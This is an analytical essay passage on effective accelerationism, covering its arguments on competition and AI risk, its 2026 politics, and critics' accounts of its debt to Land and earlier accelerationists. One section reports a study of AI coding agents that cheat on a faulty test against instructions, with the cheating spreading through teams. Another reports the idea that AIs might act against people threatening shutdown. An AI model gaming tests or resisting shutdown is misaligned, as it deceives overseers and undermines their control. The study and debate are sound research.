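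These are decent arguments for letting many firms experiment, but "fitness" in Fisher's theorem means success at reproducing. The equivalent for a company is growth, and a company can grow while doing harm, as cigarette companies did for decades. Variation also produces terrible results, not only brilliant ones. Hsu suggested to Verdon that worried people would happily accept variety if they could cut off the very worst outcomes. Verdon replied that this is impossible, because the rare breakthroughs would be lost too. But drug trials routinely limit the worst outcomes by testing a strange new compound on a few volunteers before it is sold to millions, and medicine still advances, if more slowly.

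E/acc and Avanessian differ sharply on work and welfare. Avanessian, Srnicek and Williams welcomed the loss of jobs to machines and demanded a basic income. Andreessen says a basic income would make people "zoo animals to be farmed by the state" and expects job growth to continue forever. He relies on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still hires the secretary, because typing would take time away from surgery. The principle shows that people would have something to sell, but not that they could live on what they earned, particularly if a machine could do the secretary's work for less than it costs to feed the secretary.

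Verdon's views on regulation have softened a little. He told Manifold that he once wanted pure decentralisation but now thinks some balance is necessary, perhaps with one simple setting chosen at the top, as a central bank sets an interest rate. For now, though, he thinks "no regulation is best". He also wants a constitutional right to own AI computing power, modelled on the American right to bear arms.

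### Would competition make AI safe?

The strongest part of e/acc is its fear of concentrated power, which doesn't depend on thermodynamics. Verdon thinks the greatest danger is a wide gap in capability, because a company or government with far better AI than everyone else could predict and manipulate people. Rules that let only a few approved laboratories develop AI would help create that gap. He says good leaders are no protection, because a powerful central system attracts people who want to seize it. He therefore supports open-source AI, which anyone can download and run. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* (December 2023), he compares distributing AI widely to error correction in quantum computers, where engineers spread information over many parts so that damage to a few does not destroy it.

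He and Hsu add that a ban on advanced AI would have to cover the whole world, down to "every person in a basement". This is a serious objection to a permanent ban, because a government able to enforce one would have the power to do much else. It is less convincing against limits on the largest models, because their developers need enormous data centres, which are easier to find than individual people.

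Verdon also expects the market to make AI safer. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that whoever deploys an AI should be liable for the harm it does, so businesses will avoid unreliable AI products and independent auditors will emerge to test for reliability.

Later in the interview, Fridman raised an argument from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who agrees that AI development is a kind of evolution but thinks natural selection will favour AIs over humans. A company that keeps a person in charge of every decision may lose to one that lets its AI act alone, so competition could push people out. Verdon replied by comparing the market to the domestication of wolves. People run the AIs that are useful to them, just as they kept the friendlier wolves, which eventually became dogs. He added that humans working with AI make a powerful combination and that AI alone might not beat it. That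 may be true for now, but nothing in his theory requires it to stay true. The comparison also doesn't cover AIs that might become cleverer than the people choosing between them, as wolves never did.

Customers can reward only the safety they can see, and they mostly pay to protect themselves. For example, an AI that finds security flaws in other people's computers may serve its buyer perfectly. Liability for harm to others helps, but it requires laws and courts, and it cannot work after a disaster that leaves nobody to sue.

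Adding competitors can increase the danger. Suppose each laboratory has a 1 per cent chance per year of releasing something that kills everyone, and that these risks are independent. With one laboratory, humanity has a 99 per cent chance of surviving the year. With a hundred, the chance is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. Decentralisation protects against failures that the survivors can repair. Verdon answers that good AIs will defend us against bad ones. They might stop many cyberattacks, but a pandemic could spread faster than anyone can make a vaccine.

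Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gives some experimental evidence of how AIs behave in groups. He gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed the test, and agents could pass it only by cheating in a way the instructions forbade. In one experiment, only 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of each other's work, 94 per cent of agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

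Rejecting the cheat helped less than one would hope. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. In these networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one.

This counts against the assumption that having many AIs is enough to keep them honest. But agents in a team are an imperfect test of how rival firms behave. The agents shared their work openly, whereas competitors hide theirs, and they couldn't lose customers or be sued. Every agent in the large networks ran on the same model, so the networks lacked the variety that Verdon says makes competition work. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only one kind of task.

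Some of his results favour e/acc. Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so a mixed group of models might resist better than a uniform one. In the networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without them. A fairer test would have different companies' agents compete, with buyers who discover the defects only later. Cheating might well still spread under those conditions, because firms imitate whatever their rivals get paid for.

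### How large is the risk?

Verdon does not think extinction is likely. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he expects AI to improve exponentially, without the sudden runaway that some researchers fear. Exponential improvement can still be fast, since something that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold in five years.

Verdon's second reason is that today's AIs have little drive to keep running, since they start up, work from their notes and shut down again. He concedes that this could change, and that machines with such a drive might act against people who threatened to shut them down. Safety researchers have a similar worry, but Verdon puts much of the blame on the people making the threats.

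He also thinks worrying about doom makes it more likely, and he calls this hyperstition, a word he borrows from Land's circle. He has a point about the AI industry, because people who feared powerful AI described it so vividly that businessmen wanted to build it. But fearing an outcome can also help people prevent it, as when engineers imagine a bridge collapsing and build a stronger one.

Andreessen emphasizes the harm of delay, and calls deaths that a delayed AI would have prevented "a form of murder". Suppose AI would save a million lives a year and a safety rule delays it by one year. A million people would die because of the delay, while extinction would kill eight billion. Counting only people now alive, the rule is worth having if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 8,000. If it doesn't reduce the risk at all, the delay causes a million deaths with no benefit. The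 argument therefore depends on whether caution works, which calling the deaths murder does not help to settle.

The two sides also differ on what would count as a disaster. Jezos and bayeslord say e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and Verdon, the movement's founder, told Hsu he was at peace with a future that includes machines with no ties to humans. Andreessen insists that the machines work for us, so someone who joins because of his promises is relying on assurances that Verdon doesn't quite give.

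### The movement in late 2026

E/acc has done well in Washington since Donald Trump won the 2024 election. "We won, right? At least for now," Verdon told Manifold, adding that he was aligned with the administration and liked its deregulation. The government has also taken up e/acc's favourite target, effective altruism. Mathur (2026) recounts in *P(doom)* that in September 2026 an account linked to the Department of War posted that the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country". Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that critics call such attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI. It is hard to say how much of this e/acc caused, since investors generally like deregulation and would have asked for it anyway.

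Voters have been less friendly. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) describes a "Tech Right" that wants one federal AI law to override state ones. Its political groups spent $27.9 million on the 2026 midterm elections, while groups that favour AI safety or populist limits on the industry spent $44.4 million. The industry lost 40 out of 41 local votes on data centres. Verdon had already asked whether the pendulum was swinging back.

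Part of the industry is also moving towards limits on AI. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, agree with e/acc that competition drives progress and helps to prevent concentrated power, but they also want limits on how far AI may surpass people. Laboratories would have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold, and the limits could loosen as confidence grew (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Still, the industry does not divide neatly into two camps. According to Gage, Brockman and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to the same political network as Andreessen, who gave the same amount.

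An agreement among the leading laboratories is close to the "government backed AI cartel" that Verdon has warned about since 2023. But his own best argument supports some kind of limit. If a wide capability gap lets one party control another, he should also worry about the gap between a superintelligence and everyone else, no matter how many companies own one. He answers that people will keep up by merging with the machines, which would have to happen about as fast as the machines improve.

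## What critics say effective accelerationism took from earlier writers

Critics disagree about where e/acc came from. Mattie Colquhoun, a writer shaped by the CCRU and the blogs that followed it, thinks it is a diluted version of older accelerationism, including Land's. The philosopher Émile Torres traces it to Silicon Valley's transhumanists, who want to improve human beings with technology. Noys, who named accelerationism, thinks e/acc grew out of a flaw that the left-wing and right-wing versions shared from the start.

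### A centrist accelerationism

Colquhoun, who blogs as Xenogothic and still identifies as an accelerationist, dismisses e/acc in the post *Effective Accelerationism* as a "rebranding of neoliberalist market optimism". Colquhoun sees accelerationism as a name for revolutionary feeling and finds none in e/acc. The post quotes the technology executive Garry Tan, who objected when a YouTuber linked e/acc to the older movement. Tan called himself "a moderate Democrat and centrist" who wanted abundance for everyone.

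Colquhoun judges e/acc by the standard of Mark Fisher, a CCRU member who later moved to the left. Fisher wrote that accelerationists should speed up the processes "that capitalism cannot but obstruct". File sharing is a fair example, because when people began copying songs for free around the year 2000, record companies went to court to stop them. A follower of Fisher would have pushed file sharing further, because it made people want something the companies couldn't sell them. Colquhoun says e/acc "backs the logics of neoliberal capital absolutely", and on that description it would have sided with the companies.

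By this standard e/acc does slightly better than Colquhoun allows. In March 2023 Andreessen joined Verdon and bayeslord for a live discussion, transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). Someone had just leaked the weights of Llama, a language model that Meta had meant for approved researchers. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. One speaker called the leak "amazing", and Verdon praised the idea of a culture in which people copy and share models freely. Neither was defending Meta's property, but they saw free copying as a way to improve the market rather than leave it, because they expected more competitors to build better models.

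### The Extropians

Torres gave their account in *How Effective Accelerationism Divides Silicon Valley*, an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us. Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The Extropians were the first organised transhumanists. In the early 1990s they expected free markets to deliver the technology they wanted and put Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* on their reading list. Their mailing list also brought together Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became leading voices on the dangers of AI.

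On this account, the quarrel between e/acc and its opponents in the AI safety movement is "a family dispute", because both want to build superhuman AI, merge with machines and settle space. On a five-foot-wide map of ideologies, Torres would place e/acc and longtermism an inch apart, and people who study the harm AI already does three feet away.

Torres's evidence includes the name of Verdon's company, Extropic, and Verdon's remark that the e/acc future contains "a pinch of cosmism". The name is weak evidence, since a physicist who builds a doctrine on entropy might well choose a word for its opposite. Verdon's own account of his past is better evidence. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, he recalls having a "posthumanist/transhumanist bent" before e/acc existed. Torres also reports that Verdon did not know Land's work until he was writing the movement's manifesto. In Turing Church's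 *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, an old member of the Extropian lists writes that e/acc is really about "all the things we used to discuss" there.

Jezos and bayeslord reject the claimed resemblance. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, they call it "awfully anthropocentric" to treat transhumanism as the only moral path, because they are willing to see intelligence leave the human body altogether. Torres also understates the political distance by calling it an inch. A shared goal won't prevent disaster if one group wants stronger safeguards and the other wants to remove them.

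The newsletter Ecstatic Integration suggests a way to combine Torres's account with Colquhoun's by describing the CCRU's theory as "a nihilist version of Californian Extropianism". This would put Land in the same family as the Extropians. The CCRU and the Extropians were active at the same time, though, and may simply have read the same science fiction.

### Technology as myth

Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, argues that accelerationists replaced the left's fear of technology with love for it, and so examined it no more closely than before. He says that both wings of accelerationism turned technology "from a social reality into a mythic force", as the Italian Futurists had done with the motor car. In his view, accelerationists therefore lose sight of who owns and controls the machines, and can offer only the "pseudo-solution" of merging with them. Noys thinks e/acc borrows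 from Land and from science fiction. For example, it promises a future in which corporations are living beings, which the novelist William Gibson had imagined as a nightmare. He adds that if e/acc's founders misunderstood accelerationism, the misunderstanding grew out of tensions already within it.

Andreessen's writing fits this description well. In *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, Farrell (2023) counted at least 113 uses of "we believe" in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Paris Marx, who interviewed Torres, noticed that Andreessen quotes the Futurist leader Filippo Marinetti without naming him in that passage. Noys blames Nietzsche for much of the accelerationists' tone, and in the 2023 discussion Andreessen used Nietzsche's phrase "slave morality" for the guilt he sees in effective altruists.

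Spike Art Magazine's *Nick Land November* accepts that part of Land's forecast has come true but argues that policy and business decisions brought it about, while companies used "the fantasy of technological inevitability" as cover. For example, an employer might tell staff that AI has made redundancies unavoidable when the employer has chosen to make them.

Noys's charge fits Avanessian better than Williams and Srnicek, who insist that technology will not free anyone without political struggle. Avanessian and Hennig urged the left to spread its own hyperstitions, or myths made on purpose. Verdon described a similar method in 2023, when he said e/acc was designed as "a memetic warfare weapon of positivity". This is the closest likeness between Avanessian and e/acc, but Verdon need not have got the method from Avanessian, because hyperstition comes from Land's circle.

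In *On Accelerationism* (2016), published six years before e/acc began, the media historian Fred Turner reviewed the Reader, a book by Noys, and *Inventing the Future* (2015), in which Srnicek and Williams expanded their Manifesto. He found a different likeness, arguing that Srnicek and Williams's programme owed "a great deal to the neoliberal imagination it aims to challenge". They wanted computers to coordinate an automated economy so that people could work when they liked, which sounded to Turner like "a marketing campaign for Uber". Uber drivers also choose their hours, but they pay for the car and have no say in how the company runs. Turner asked who would sit in the command chairs of a new Cybersyn, and whether everyone else would communicate with those people only through data.

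Turner was describing Uber and similar companies when he wrote that a vision of sharing owed more to Hayek than to Marx. He did not equate left accelerationism with Silicon Valley. He thought Srnicek and Williams made a sensible case for a basic income and credited them with not asking people to dissolve into ones and zeros, as the internet libertarian John Perry Barlow had.

His comparison also leaves out ownership. In an interview with Gureev (2018), in *Beyond Endless Winter*, Srnicek suggested that users could own and manage Twitter as a cooperative, an arrangement Uber does not offer its drivers. But a cooperative with hundreds of millions of members would still need managers, so Turner's question about the command chairs remains a good one.

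### Comparing the texts

The table sets the left-wing authors in the Reader beside Land and the two founders who wrote the *Notes*.

| | Left-wing authors in the Reader | Land | Jezos and bayeslord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techno-capital | Capitalism built the technology but now holds it back | One process that feeds itself and has no other purpose | One process that adapts and makes civilisation grow |
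| Value of intelligence | It lets people govern themselves by reason | One should side with it, whoever or whatever has it | It finds energy and should spread through the universe |
| Place of humans | They can remake themselves and choose the goals | They are temporary hosts | They are one form of intelligence among others |
| The state | Plans the economy under collective control | Restrains capital, unless it becomes a company itself | Should let markets adapt without central control |
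| After capitalism | A planned economy with much less work | Capitalism carries on without us | Capitalism expands into space |

The left-wing authors did not want to preserve human nature as it is. Srnicek told Gureev that he and Williams had hoped for a "post-human and post-capitalist vision of the future". In the Reader, the philosopher Reza Negarestani writes of "the labour of the inhuman", but *Accelerationism, Prometheanism and Mythotechnesis* points out that his essay is not antihuman. In these writers' view, people remake themselves and can argue about what they should become.

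The founders of e/acc come close to Land's view of the state. In a footnote to the *Notes*, they imagine an archipelago of "network states" that compete for members and money, so that the better forms of government spread. Land has long wanted small states to compete in this way, but the founders credit the idea to the investor Balaji Srinivasan. Land goes further. In Lê's *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, he admires Yarvin's proposal to turn the state into a corporation with tradeable shares.

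### Borrowing without credit

Critics who accuse e/acc of distorting its sources tend to combine several charges. The charge that it took Land's ideas without acknowledging him is mostly untrue. In another footnote, Jezos and bayeslord acknowledge that Land also stressed the intelligence of capitalism, and they credit him with the "original founding text for accelerationism", though they don't say which text they mean. Their word "also" suggests that they reached the idea separately. However, they use "technocapital singularity", a phrase from the opening of Land's *Meltdown*, without attribution.

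Andreessen is more generous, crediting Land with the term "techno-capital machine" and, as Sobchak notes, listing him among his "patron saints". In October 2025 Andreessen's investment firm gave Land part of a show, *Monitoring the Situation #3* (Land, Dell, Boyle and colleagues, 2025), and billed him as "Silicon Valley's favorite Dark Enlightenment philosopher". According to the abstract of Breland's *Merchants of Death*, the movement's proponents distance themselves from Land. Andreessen doesn't, and neither does Verdon, who according to Torres has said on Twitter that he is aligned with Land.

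Jezos and bayeslord give the left no credit in the *Notes*, where they never mention the Manifesto, the Reader, Srnicek or Avanessian. None of these is on Andreessen's list either. In the 2023 discussion, bayeslord said that accelerationism was controversial on the left because of versions that left-wing news outlets had covered some years before. But there is little sign that e/acc borrowed anything from left-wing writers. Its launch announcement, quoted in The New Atlantis, calls it a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", which is probably about right.

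### Dropping the anti-capitalist aim

E/acc plainly does not aim to end capitalism. But its founders can hardly have removed that aim from Land's philosophy, because Land had abandoned it by the mid-1990s. Colquhoun acknowledges that Land admired capitalism while the other accelerationists wanted to get beyond it. The charge that e/acc's founders removed the aim therefore holds only if left and right accelerationists belonged to one movement with one purpose.

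Srnicek denies that left and right accelerationism are connected. He told Gureev that talk of the two presupposes "some common basis between the two", and that he had never seen anything interesting come of it. He and Williams had intended their accelerationism as "a very Marxist project", and he now found the word "accelerationism" useless. He is right about the aims, but the two sides were less separate than he suggests. Williams worked out his position in 2013 by arguing with Land, concluding in e-flux that "capital alone will not deliver" a radically new society. Avanessian and Mackay then put both sides in one book, which encouraged readers to treat them as branches of a single school.

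Srnicek also shares a starting point with Andreessen. In his interview, Srnicek asked why growth, productivity and wages had all been slowing since the 1970s, and Andreessen said in the 2023 discussion that stagnation had been society's main problem since then. Srnicek blames capitalism, whereas Andreessen blames a culture that gives moral credit to people who obstruct progress. Srnicek and Verdon both fear that a few companies will control AI. Srnicek would counter such power with public or cooperative ownership, and Verdon with more competitors.

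This helps explain why the same word appealed to both camps, though it doesn't prove that one borrowed from the other. In 2017 Srnicek thought another "AI winter", a long slump in progress, was quite possible, but it did not come. His worry about monopoly has proved more accurate.

E/acc's supporters answer the charge by defending capitalism. In the 2023 discussion, Andreessen explained the old idea that one should intensify capitalism in order to break it. Another speaker answered that capitalism "keeps giving", and Andreessen added, "It's actually good."

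### Dropping Land's view of humans

The charge that e/acc has dropped Land's pessimism about humans is the best supported, at least against Andreessen. His manifesto declares, "The techno-capital machine works for us," while Land thinks that we work for it. Acid Horizon's *Effective Accelerationism*, a podcast episode with Colquhoun, attributes this to ignorance and says the manifesto "fails to understand its own influences". But in the 2023 transcript, Andreessen gave a fair summary of Land, including the view that people are the machine's slaves and cannot stop it, though he admitted that he was no expert and had not read Deleuze. This suggests that he understood Land's view when he contradicted it in the manifesto seven months later. His fault is that he names Land as the source of the term without telling readers that Land drew the opposite conclusion.

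Andreessen and Verdon are optimistic because they think the market rewards whatever is useful, so a machine that runs on markets must serve people. But prices measure usefulness to whoever is paying, so the machine serves people only while they are its customers or owners. If an automated mining company sold copper to an automated chip maker and bought chips in return, their trade could grow for years without producing anything a person wanted.

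Verdon has kept more of Land's ideas than Andreessen has, since he gives humans no special claim on the future. Unlike Land, though, he cares about consciousness. According to a commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, Verdon answered the accusation that he would accept extinction by saying he doesn't expect AI to kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness would be worth less. This is a good reason not to want such a world, but it is no reason to think AI will prevent one, since bad outcomes happen all the time.

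The philosopher Vincent Lê reads Land more sympathetically. In *The no-human future*, Lê (2026) argues that Land's one aim throughout his political changes has been to attack human narcissism. In the late 1980s Land expected a revolution to break the habit of seeing the universe as centred on us. By 1993 he thought capitalism would do it better, because a superintelligence would show people how limited their own minds are. Lê says both the white supremacist terrorists who call themselves accelerationists and the technology investors have misunderstood Land, since they expect acceleration to give them a world they want.

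This explains why Land could change sides so completely, and it makes Verdon a more faithful reader of him than Andreessen. It works less well as a defence, because Copernicus and Darwin did much to humble the species without replacing it. Land is also not a detached critic. *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), a *New Yorker* report, says he visited San Francisco's technology companies and came away thrilled, quoting him as saying, "Everyone seems to be doing amazing things."

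In these interviews Land talks about Silicon Valley more than about e/acc by name. He denies that Silicon Valley learned its ideas from him, and told Compact, in a remark d'Ancona quotes, that the influence "is completely the other way". He also seems untroubled by people who expect a happier ending than he does. He told Lê that if communists want to speed up the market because they think it will abolish work, "then I'm your brother", even though he doubts it will end where they hope. By the same reasoning, he would have no cause to correct Andreessen, whose money speeds up the process regardless of what Andreessen believes about it.

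Land has not softened his view for his new admirers. At a party during the San Francisco visit, the musician Grimes asked him whether people could direct self-improving AI towards human ends or whether it would eat the universe. Land predicted that AI would persuade her that "technology eating the universe is more beautiful".
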